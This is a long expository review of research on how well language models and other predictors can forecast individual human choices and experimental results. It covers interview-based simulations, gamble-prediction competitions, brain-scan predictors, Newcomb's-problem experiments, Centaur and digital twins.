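*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model can answer for a particular person. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their life story and their views on current issues, and asking follow-up questions. Participants then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and circumstances), took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

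The researchers gave the model each participant's interview transcript and told it to answer survey questions as that person would. They dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, which left 150. In the latest version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched 69.4% of participants' answers. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

| Method | Answers predicted correctly | Relative score (accuracy ÷ 79.5%) | Share of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% closed |
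|---|---|---|---|
| Always the sample's commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent given age, gender, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Agent given the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Agent given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers, given the same | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

The study is best known for a figure of 85%, which *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) still cites. That figure comes from an earlier analysis and is the agents' accuracy divided by participants' agreement with themselves. Reading it as "right 85% of the time" overstates the agents' accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

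Relative scores can make weak predictors look better than they are. Giving everybody the most common answer uses no information about individuals, yet it scores 75%. Relative scores can also exceed 100%, and a perfect predictor of Ana would score 80 ÷ 68, or 118%. If the two sets of answers were independent, the noise ceiling for the whole survey lies between 79.5% and about 89% (the square root of 0.795). The last column of the table is more informative because it measures improvement over the base rate. By that measure, agents given the interview got halfway from the base rate to matching a person's own consistency, while agents given age, gender and politics barely improved on the base rate.

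A better model would remove some of the remaining error. Given the same interviews and survey answers, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the smaller model (Qwen3.5-27B) before any extra training. Training the smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions helped more, raising its accuracy to 75.2%. That training was of little use without detailed information about the person, since a version trained and tested on demographic facts alone was right only 62.2% of the time.

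The earlier analysis used GPT-4o, a far weaker model than Claude Opus 5.5, yet the relative score for interviews has risen only from 85% to 87%. The comparison is rough, because the two versions may not score exactly the same questions, but it suggests that what people said in the interviews now limits the agents more than the model's ability does. Park and colleagues found that interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten, as when a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. More of the same talk adds little. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

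The agents did much worse on economic games, in which participants decided, for instance, how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents with both the interview and the survey answers missed a participant's choice by 0.29 on average. Agents with only demographic facts missed by 0.27, and a rule that predicts the average choice in each game would have missed by 0.28. Participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21, so even a very good predictor might not have improved on the average by much, but the agents with interview and survey answers did not improve on it at all. The agents tended to pick the option that earned the most money, which people often don't. What people say about themselves in a two-hour interview may be a poor guide to how they behave when money is at stake.

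The agents also took part in five published experiments, which tested how well they predicted aggregate results. Effects were larger among the agents than among the human participants, by a median factor of 4.9, but the largest effects among the agents were mostly also the largest among the participants.

### The predictable part of a choice

A low score is hard to interpret without knowing the best score anyone could get. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, give an example: 55% accuracy would be a striking success for predicting whether a share price will rise and a miserable failure for predicting the movement of a planet. They propose a measure called completeness:

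completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) ÷ (error of a naive rule − irreducible error)

Suppose random guessing is wrong 50% of the time, a theory is wrong 40% of the time, and the best possible predictor with the same information is wrong 30% of the time. The theory is then 50% complete.

The irreducible error is hard to estimate, but researchers can do it when many people face exactly the same problem. They look up what the others did and use it to make the best single forecast for that problem. With enough people, no predictor that sees only the problem can do better. This "table lookup" needs many observations of each case, so it works for a fixed list of gambles but would not work for two-hour life stories, because no two are alike.

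Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to the kind of task that Andrews and colleagues used, in which people put a price on gambles. The leading theory, cumulative prospect theory, assumes that people treat gains and losses differently and distort probabilities. It was 95% complete. Its mean squared error was still 67.38, so its predictions were typically off by about eight units of money. Nearly all of that error comes from people pricing the same gamble differently. A superintelligence given only the gamble could achieve at most the remaining 5% of the possible improvement. It would need information about the person to do better, and the theory would then be less complete because the irreducible error would be lower.

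A high score can also come from flexibility. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* notes that machine-learning methods usually score high on completeness because they can fit almost any pattern. Economists therefore pair completeness with "restrictiveness", which *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes as a test of how well a theory can fit invented data. A theory that fits invented data badly and real data well has captured something about people. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) scores a theory on the whole range of predictions it makes before anyone tunes it, so a theory with many badly fitting versions scores lower. Flexibility does no harm when predicting familiar gambles from plentiful data, but it matters when the gambles change, as Andrews and colleagues found with their black-box models.

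### Competitions to predict gambles

Researchers who compare theories on their own data can favour their own theory without meaning to. In a choice prediction competition, the organisers publish some results, keep others back, and invite anyone to forecast the hidden ones. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2018 contest. Entrants received data on 210 problems, each a choice between two gambles, and had to predict how often people would choose each gamble in 60 new problems. Twenty teams submitted a model.

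The organisers scored entries by their "equivalent number of observations". To predict how often the next person will choose gamble A, you could average the choices of other people facing the same problem. The score is roughly how many people you would need before that average predicted better than the model. The winner scored 23.7. The best entry without machine learning came second with 22.7, a difference that could easily be luck. The only entry that used no psychological theory scored 15.2 and came 16th.

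The winner combined machine learning with the predictions and components of a psychological model called BEAST, developed by Ido Erev, Plonsky and others. BEAST assumes that people compare the average payoffs of the two gambles and imagine a few possible outcomes of each. They may imagine outcomes at the stated odds, treat every outcome as equally likely, expect the worst, or look only at whether they would gain or lose. In problems with known odds and no feedback, BEAST's forecasts of how often people chose a gamble had a typical error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 14 for the best version of prospect theory that Plonsky and colleagues tried.

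That result seems to conflict with prospect theory's 95% completeness, but Fudenberg and colleagues warn that completeness depends on which gambles the experimenters choose, and the competition drew its problems from a much wider range. Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, investigated a similar conflict. A version of prospect theory had come first in a 2022 comparison of 58 models on more than 1,800 choice problems, but the comparison left out BEAST because it predicts by simulation and is awkward to fit. When Agassi and Plonsky added BEAST, prospect theory still did best on problems that researchers had designed by hand. BEAST matched or beat it on randomly selected problems when the models had to predict people they had no data on.

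Plonsky, Apel and colleagues later reported that the winning model, now named BEAST-GB, also outperforms deep learning on large data sets, so theory can improve predictions even when data are plentiful. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025), Enke, Griffiths and colleagues collected more than 90,000 choices from people playing over 2,400 simple two-player games for the first time. Here, however, a neural network trained on the choices predicted them better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. The theories had missed regularities in the data, and a more intelligent predictor should be able to remove errors of this kind.

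Most of these contests concern aggregate behaviour, but the 2018 competition had a separate track for predicting the choices of particular people. Entrants in that track received those people's choices in other problems.

### People who try to be random

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses each side with probability one half, independently every time, cannot lose in the long run. People find it surprisingly hard to make such random choices in their heads.

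In the 1950s, two engineers at Bell Labs, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, built machines that exploited the difficulty. Shannon's, the simpler of the two, sorted each point in the game into one of eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had repeated their choice or switched in between. For each situation, it stored whether the player had repeated or switched next on the last two occasions. If they had done the same thing both times, it predicted they would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random.

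Hagelbarger's machine won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds against human players. That is a small edge, but luck would almost never produce it over so many rounds. Shannon's machine beat Hagelbarger's by about 55 to 45. Even 53% accuracy on a single choice would be enough to create Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes, but Hagelbarger's machine needed earlier rounds to make its predictions.

Modern data contain far more of these patterns than the standard theories describe. Fudenberg and colleagues studied people who were trying to imitate a sequence of coin tosses, and used the seven previous entries to predict the next. There are only 128 possible runs of seven, so a table can record what people tend to write after each. The best theory they tested captured 24% of what the table did. A more intelligent predictor could look for patterns that span longer runs or are specific to one person.

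Completeness measures how much of the predictable part of behaviour a predictor captures, but that part may be small. Suppose the strongest pattern in what people write is that they put tails after two heads in a row 60% of the time. Even a predictor that has found every pattern can't be right more than 60% of the time. If someone chooses by flipping a fair coin, the best possible predictor does no better than the naive one, so there is no predictable part and the formula for completeness would divide by zero.

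Tossing a coin is Scriven's randomising strategy, and it works only if the player follows the result. Suppose a player does so nine times in ten and otherwise falls into a habit that the machine predicts perfectly. The machine will be right 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55% of the time, better than Hagelbarger's machine did. Most random-number generators on computers are ordinary programs that calculate a long, patternless-looking list from a starting number, so a predictor that had the program and the starting number could calculate the same list. A device that draws on radioactive decay avoids this weakness because it doesn't use a starting number.

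### Brain recordings

A predictor might try to use brain activity instead of studying habits. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008), people in a brain scanner pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. A new letter appeared on a screen every half second, and participants reported which one they had been looking at when they decided. The researchers then trained a program to predict from the pattern of activity in each part of the brain whether participants would press left or right.

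A region at the very front of the brain carried some information about the choice seven seconds before the person was aware of deciding. The scanner measures changes in blood flow, which lag behind the activity of neurons, so Soon and colleagues put the true lead at up to ten seconds. The accuracy was low, and the published graphs for the early regions run only from 50% to 60%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, because participants pressed the two buttons about equally often. The program could also partly predict when the person would decide, up to five seconds ahead.

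Part of the shortfall may lie in the scanner. Even for the regions that control the hand, at the moment of the button press, the graphs run only to 75%. A better instrument might do much better, but these data can't show how much, because they don't distinguish a weak signal from a decision the brain has not yet settled. The result has held up. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner and again found the earliest information at the front of the brain. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a later study by the same group, in which people chose between two arithmetical operations and the scans again gave some indication of the choice a few seconds ahead.

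A predictor without a scanner might also reach 55% to 60% accuracy by using the habits that the penny-matching machines exploited. Soon and colleagues report that they ruled out a carry-over of brain signals from one trial to the next. Measuring what the scan adds would still require comparing the scan-based predictions with those of a predictor that sees only the previous button presses.

Signals closer to the movement are stronger. The readiness potential is a slow electrical change over the brain's motor areas that usually builds up in about the last second before a voluntary movement. In a 2016 experiment, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues trained a computer to detect it from electrodes on the scalp. People earned points by pressing a button. When the computer detected that they were about to move, it showed a stop signal, and they had to cancel the movement.

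People could defy a prediction that they were about to move if the signal came early enough. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* reports that people could stop a movement after the readiness potential had begun, but only until about 200 milliseconds before the movement started. *Probing for Intentions* cites an earlier estimate of about 130 milliseconds, from a different method. Unlike Ismael's box, which does the opposite of any prediction it receives and always has time to react, a person has a deadline, which these experiments measure. Someone warned half a second before a predicted movement can still stop it, but a warning a tenth of a second before is too late.

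People have less control over the readiness potential than over the movement. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, participants saw the size of their readiness potential after every movement and tried to move in a way that made it as small as possible. The researchers found no evidence that anyone succeeded. *There Is No Free Won't* reports that the choice to respond at once or to hold back and wait was also related to the state of people's brains just before they were told to decide.

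All of these choices were arbitrary, since nobody in the scanner had a reason to prefer one button over the other. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments suggesting that the readiness potential is absent before more deliberate choices. Brain signals that predict a button press may therefore be of little use in predicting whether someone will accept a job. But a deliberate choice depends more on the person's reasons, which a predictor can often learn by asking.

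### Newcomb's problem in the laboratory

Newcomb's problem requires predicting a considered choice before the person has finished thinking about it. The philosopher Peter Slezak suggested the brain-recording predictor that Neal rejected for giving less than half a second's notice. In *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (2013), Slezak argued that such an experiment would be easy to run.

Most laboratory versions have had no working predictor. In their 1992 experiment, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told participants that a computer program had already predicted their choice, and that it had previously been right for about 92% of the people who took one box and 83% of those who took both. The program was fictitious, so these figures are not evidence of what any machine can predict.

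*Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* reports a measured accuracy of 73% in predicting participants' choices, though this is hard to judge without a base rate. The researchers recorded how people moved the mouse both while the computer explained the task and while they chose. These movements also seemed to show how undecided participants were. If so, a predictor could use the same recordings to judge how confident to be, which would help even when it could not tell what the person would choose.

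In their 2026 experiments, Naito and Shirado measured belief and accuracy separately, and gave participants no information about how accurate the sham "AI system" was. By Neal's conditions, a genuine Newcomb problem requires players to have strong evidence of the predictor's accuracy. In the second study, after choosing but before seeing the result, participants estimated that the AI was right about 62% of the time. Those whose boxes had been filled by an openly random process correctly estimated its accuracy at about 50%.

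Believing that an AI had predicted their choice made people more likely to take one box. Between 42% and 45% did so, compared with 15% when they thought the contents were random. In an earlier study with 200 people, the figures were 41% and 26%. In imagined situations, such as a job interview, a prediction by a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than one by an AI, so the effect is not specific to machines.

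Belief in the predictor explains less of this than one might expect. With $3 in the uncertain box and $1 in the other, Lewis's threshold is (1 + 1/3)/2, or about 67%. At the average estimate of 62%, even someone who reasoned evidentially should have taken both boxes:

- from one box: 0.62 × $3 = $1.86
- from both boxes: 0.62 × $1 + 0.38 × $4 = $2.14

Some participants will have thought the AI was more accurate than the average participant did, which could have given them a reason to take one box. But those who took one box and those who took both gave similar estimates of its accuracy. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they treated their own choice as tied to the prediction.

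Players in the five-round study saw after every round whether the system had predicted them correctly, but their estimate of its accuracy stayed at about 58%. That was too high at first, when the system did no better than chance. It was roughly correct by the last round, after some players' choices had moved closer to the system's fixed forecasts.

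## Experiments on people in new situations

In most of those laboratory tests, the predictors had data on the same task or very similar ones. Several recent studies removed that advantage, either by changing one detail of a familiar experiment or by asking people questions from research that was still unpublished.

### Centaur

Centaur is a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on text transcripts of 160 experiments. In these experiments, 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose, and the training adjusted the model only to predict the choices.

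The team kept back a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tested Centaur on experiments absent from its training data. The score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 on the new participants, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.44, or 64%. The table converts the other scores in the same way.

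| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialist psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar kind of task with a new number of options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training | 19% | 15% | none available |

(Only figures in the same row are comparable, because a task with more options is harder to predict.)

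The new story differed only slightly from the original, in which players pick one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and look for treasure there. In the test, they rode magic carpets instead. The third row comes from a game in which players choose repeatedly among three options with unknown payouts and learn from the results. Centaur had trained on games of this kind with two options and with more than three, but never with three. The specialist model did badly on this game, given that a blind guess would assign each option a probability of 33%.

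Only the last row covers a new domain. Binz and colleagues deliberately kept logical reasoning out of the training, then tested Centaur on people answering questions based on the Law School Admission Test. Training on other experiments raised the figure from 15% to 19%. But questions in that exam normally have five answer options. If these did too, a forecast that gave every option 20% would have done slightly better than Centaur.

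The other tests are also easier than they look, because Centaur is given everything the participant has done so far in the session. By the fiftieth round of a game, it has that person's 49 earlier choices. In a harder test, the team had Centaur play whole sessions with its own choices in place of a participant's. In one two-option game it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and it explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did. This shows that Centaur can play like a typical participant, but not that it could predict a particular person's session from the start.

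### Completing a story about an experiment

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* that Centaur's breadth is an illusion. They imagine a demon that can list exactly what an agent does in any experiment. The demon would judge Centaur's task to be identical in all 160 experiments, because each time Centaur reads the start of a story about someone in a psychology experiment and supplies the next word.

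The same group had argued in *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. A theory of memory rules out some things, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur does not. With suitable training data, it could probably learn to predict people whose memories worked that way.

Someone who wants only to predict people can accept all of this. Orr and colleagues acknowledge that models like Centaur may become more accurate at predicting some patterns of behaviour in experiments. How Centaur reaches its answers still matters when the task changes, because a correct account of how people think should carry over to new tasks, while a summary of past stories may not. In the tests above, however, the models with an explicit psychological mechanism transferred worse than Centaur.

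Centaur can only handle experiments described in words, but some of the original experiments used pictures or time pressure. Orr and colleagues pointed out that Centaur's developers had not tested whether people behaved the same way in the written versions. A predictor of this kind could miss anything the written version leaves out.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) raise a different doubt in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They tested other language models on the spaceship task, giving them reference material about how it works but no special training on it. These models came close to Centaur's fit to human choices, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. The task is standard in psychology, so a language model may know a good deal about how people approach it before being trained on their choices.

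Other critics suspected that, because people often repeat themselves, Centaur might predict each choice from the earlier ones and ignore what the experiment was about. Two small studies found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when researchers removed the instructions or left only the sequence of choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this more thoroughly on smaller models that they had trained on Centaur's data. They kept the layout of each transcript and all the person's choices, but replaced what the person had seen, and the results of each choice, with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and pushed them below chance, so the sequence of choices was not enough, at least for these smaller models.

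### Assistants as predictors

Companies make AI assistants by first training a "base model" that only continues text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and reason correctly. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base models with post-trained ones on Psych-201, a data set of 25.9 million responses by 208,021 people. It is larger than its predecessor, Centaur's data set, and includes more children and more people from different cultures.

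The base model predicted people better than the assistant made from it in almost every comparison. The difference was small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But it has grown, rising in Alibaba's Qwen family from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.13 in the third and 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models were getting better at predicting people.

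Binz and colleagues found that the answer an assistant rated most likely was right less often than the base model's. Overconfidence alone would not explain this, because it would distort the assistant's probabilities without changing which answer it rated most likely. They suggest that training to give correct answers overwrites what the model had learned about human mistakes. The loss was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language.

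This is a fault in how companies currently train models, and a superintelligence need not have it. A maths teacher who knows the right answer can still predict which wrong answer a pupil will give. A different kind of post-training made Centaur better than its base model at predicting people, by 0.28 standard deviations on Psych-201 tasks that were new to it.

The best predictor is not always a base model. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on economic games, personality surveys and related tasks. Two large assistants, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, stood out, while models trained specially on human behaviour often did worse at predicting individuals. This is compatible with the earlier study, which compared a base model with an assistant of the same size, because *BehaviorBench* compared models of very different size and ability. Training a model to be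 an assistant makes it somewhat less accurate, but greater general ability can more than make up for it.

The researchers also used Psych-201 to test whether personal information improves predictions. Before each transcript, they added a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results, where available. The effect ranged from a loss of 0.02 standard deviations to a gain of 0.02. It was about as small in experiments on child development, where age affects behaviour. This may be partly because the transcript already shows how the person has been choosing, which would make their age less useful. The models may also have failed to infer what a person's age implied about the task.

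### Four questionnaires Chiron had not practised

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and the results of social science experiments. To predict an individual's answers, Chiron receives part of that person's record, such as some of their questionnaire answers or social media posts, and fills in the missing answers. Many of these are ratings on a scale with five or more points, and only an exact match counts as correct.

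The team tested Chiron on new people in 25 domains it had been trained on and four it had not. Those four were measures of personality (HEXACO and SAPA-2022), willingness to manipulate others (MACH-IV) and interest in different kinds of job (RIASEC). For comparison, the team gave the same records and questions to three leading models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) and to the Qwen model they had built Chiron from.

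| | Chiron | Best comparison model | Worst comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, 25 practised domains | 52.2% | 42.5% | 38.9% |
| Four domains without practice | 39.1% | 37.0% | 31.2% |

Chiron's accuracy fell by 13.1 percentage points in the four domains it had not practised on. Novelty explains only part of that drop, because the comparison models, which had practised on none of the domains, also did worse on those four. The best score among them fell by 5.5 points. If the harder questions lowered Chiron's accuracy by about as much, they account for roughly two-fifths of its drop.

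The rest is an advantage that training gave Chiron only in the domains it had practised. Its lead over the best comparison model shrank from 9.7 points to 2.1 in the new domains, though it still beat every comparison model in all four. Some of its training evidently helped with questionnaires in general, but most of the benefit came from practice on the particular questions.

The four new domains may not have been entirely new to Chiron. HEXACO, MACH-IV and RIASEC also appear in the data for another part of the project, which trained Chiron to estimate a person's psychological traits from some of their answers. Chiron had not been trained to predict individual answers to these questionnaires, but it may have learned how their questions relate to one another. Answers to a completely new questionnaire could have been harder to predict.

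### Digital twins on unpublished questions

A digital twin is a language model meant to answer as a particular person would, so that researchers can run new studies without asking that person again. Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*. They invited back people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking skills and economic choices for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, and each received all of one person's earlier answers, followed by the same new questions that person was asked.

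The main accuracy score measures distance:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between person and twin ÷ length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one point out of a possible six, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. A twin could miss every answer by one point and still get 0.833, so the score is quite different from a percentage of correct answers.

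| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means an average error of about 1.5 points. The average error was about 1.6 points for the model given no information about the person, and about 2.2 for random answers. Most of the improvement over random answers therefore came from general patterns in how people respond. The 500 answers reduced the error by less than a tenth of a point, and their advantage over 14 facts such as age, income and party was too small to distinguish from chance.

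Even random answers get a respectable score here, and a dull rule can do better still. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, always choosing the midpoint would score 0.75. (The real answers were not spread evenly, so this is not a baseline for the study, but it shows how little a score near 0.75 can mean.)

The correlation is more informative about individuals. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship between the twins' answers and the people's, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The average was 0.197, which is weak but clearly better than the 0.145 obtained from demographic facts. Differences between twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.197²).

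A twin can rank people correctly and still miss their answers, so its predictions can correlate with the real answers without being accurate. Suppose one person rates their lack of control over life at 2 and another at 4. A model that has only their demographic facts, which are similar, predicts 3 for both. Twins with the full data predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but only the full twins get the difference between the two people right.

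The result looks much worse than the one Park and colleagues obtained with interviews. The two studies used different questions, people, models and scores, so novelty can't explain all of the difference. But Peng and colleagues also found direct signs that familiarity helps. People tend to stay with the default, the option already selected. The twins showed this effect strongly in a well-known experiment but not at all in an unpublished one, probably because the model had learned the well-known result from its training text.

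The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the people did not, and to make more rational choices. Like the reasoning models tested on Psych-201, they were poor at reproducing human mistakes.

### Too little variety

Twins varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues consider this a distortion and propose that better twins should vary as much as people do. Matching human variation is the right aim for simulating a population, but not for predicting individuals.

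Suppose that 70% of people agree with a statement, and that nothing in the data distinguishes them from the rest. A predictor that answers "agree" for everyone will be right 70% of the time, but everyone in its simulated population will agree. To reproduce the real split, it would have to answer "disagree" for a random 30% of people, which would lower its accuracy to 58%, just as mixing the two forecasts lowered accuracy in the traveller's case.

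The same applies to answers on a scale. If the best possible forecasts have a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers, they should vary only a fifth as much as those answers, because a forecaster who knows little about someone should stay close to the average. Low variety in forecasts is therefore not evidence of bad reasoning about individuals. This may also be why Huang and colleagues found that the models best at predicting individuals were not always the best at reproducing the spread of answers across a population. A predictor can avoid this conflict between individual accuracy and realistic spread by giving each person probabilities, such as a 70% chance of "agree", instead of a single answer.

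### Predicting the results of experiments

A researcher testing a message often wants to know only whether it will change the average opinion. In a simple survey experiment, some people read a message, others don't, and everyone answers the same question. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 on forecasting such effects, using 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects.

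To predict an effect, the team gave GPT-4 the text of the experiment and a profile of an invented participant, and asked how that person would answer. The profiles included age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to *Der berechenbare Mensch* in the newspaper taz. The team simulated many participants in each group and then compared the groups' average answers.

The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. The correlation was also high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so the accuracy did not come only from memorised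 results.

These experiments were new to GPT-4 only in that their messages and questions had not appeared before. Reading something and answering a survey is a very familiar situation, and the participants came from a country that English-language text describes at length. GPT-4's task was also easier than the digital twins' because it only had to predict the aggregates correctly.

GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to taz, and human forecasters did much the same. A correlation can't detect this error. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect although every forecast is double the true figure. A forecaster with a record of past results can easily correct for this by measuring the usual exaggeration and dividing by it.

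Ye and colleagues found much greater exaggeration in newer models, and traced it to a lack of variety among the simulated people. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers to get a measure called Cohen's d. If a message moves people's answers by half a point and their standard deviation is one point, d is 0.5. If simulated people's answers move by the same amount but their standard deviation is only a quarter of a point, d is 2. In 15 experiments that Chiron had not trained on, the three leading models missed the true d by between 1.25 and 3.90 on average. Chiron, which had learned to produce more varied participants, missed by 0.22.

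Chiron was also much better at predicting when a message would have no significant effect. It did so correctly in 14 cases, while the comparison models managed between two and five. But it missed more of the real effects, identifying 20 where the others identified 29 to 31.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues also got better results by training on people's actual responses. Training on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments improved the model's match with human answers by 36% in studies that were completely new to it.

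GPT-4 did less well on a second collection of 15 "megastudies", large projects that each compare many interventions at once. Ashokkumar and colleagues report lower correlations across the 606 effects in this collection than for the surveys. According to taz, the collection included field experiments, which measure behaviour outside a survey, and accuracy was considerably worse. Combined forecasts by human experts were no better than the model's, so the difficulty is not specific to GPT-4. The design may be partly responsible, because the differences between similar interventions can be small and therefore hard to rank.

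### From one game to another

Digital twins receive hundreds of facts about a person but make little use of them. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces each person to a few numbers and reuses those numbers from one situation to another.

A "type vector" rates how strongly a person has each of several traits, from 1 to 5. If the traits are altruism and risk aversion, (2, 4) describes a fairly selfish and cautious person. The researchers give a language model this description and the rules of a game, and ask what the person would do. They then adjust the numbers until the model's choices match the real person's as closely as possible. Five traits (altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) give 5⁵, or 3,125, possible types.

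The data came from ten roles in classic economic games. In a trust game, for instance, one player can give money to another, and gains only if the other returns enough of it. For each of 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, Jackson and colleagues set aside the person's play in one game and found the type that best fitted their play in the rest. They then gave the model that type and the rules of the omitted game, and compared its choice with the person's.

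They judged the results against a statistical model trained on other people's play in both the old games and the new one. By that standard, the types matched almost all the participants well, although nobody had fitted them to the new game. The fitted types also fell into fewer than a dozen clusters. One cluster, for example, contained highly strategic people who were inclined to take risks, but none combined strong risk aversion with high strategic sophistication.

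This is like forecasting the traveller's choice of train from what they had paid to save time on taxis and buses. It may work better than interviews for economic games, where Park's interview-based agents had little success. The methods differ too much to compare directly, but someone's past choices about money are plausibly a better guide to their next one than their life story is.

The fit does not prove that people have these motives. Jackson and colleagues warn that the language model's workings are hidden, and that another set of traits might fit even better. The games were also all well known, and language models are trained on a lot of text about how people play them, so the model may have already learned how a cautious person behaves in a trust game. Using a type to predict behaviour in a game with no published history would be a harder test, and using it to predict a decision about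 marriage or work would be harder still.

### How far better models could go

On familiar tasks, current models may be close to the noise ceiling, the limit on prediction set by people's own inconsistency. Oh and Gobet trained eight models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion adjustable settings, on Centaur's data. On new people in familiar experiments, the smallest model did almost as well as the largest. The typical probability that each model gave to a person's actual choice was between 58% and 60%, and their copy of Centaur, which has 70 billion settings, fell within the same range. Each doubling of the data also brought less improvement than the one before.

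On 18 new experiments, the range was much wider, from 36% to 45%. The largest model in each family was clearly the best, and the improvement with size showed no sign of levelling off. Training on Centaur's data also mattered less. All 14 models that Oh and Gobet trained beat the best untrained model on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. General ability therefore seems to matter most in situations that specialised training doesn't cover. This is a reason to expect a superintelligence to do better than current models in new situations, but the trend covers only small models and can't show where the improvement would stop.

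The results for digital twins are less hopeful. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek and Centaur in place of GPT-4.1 as the underlying model. None did better overall than GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.232. Perhaps the 500 answers contain little information about the new outcomes, or perhaps all these models fail to capture the same things because companies train them in similar ways.

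Training the smaller model in Park's study on other participants' answers made it more accurate with the same information about each person, so it had not been making full use of that information. But the training required answers to the same questions the model was predicting, and no such answers exist for a new situation. A superintelligence would have to work out by reasoning how old answers relate to new ones, and nobody knows how much of that relationship reasoning can recover.

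Researchers can't settle this with a table lookup, as they can for gambles, because no two people give the same 500 answers. They could instead train a statistical model on some participants' responses to the new questions and test it on the others. If the model did much better than the twins, that would show the answers contain information the twins didn't use, but if it did no better, the question would stay open.

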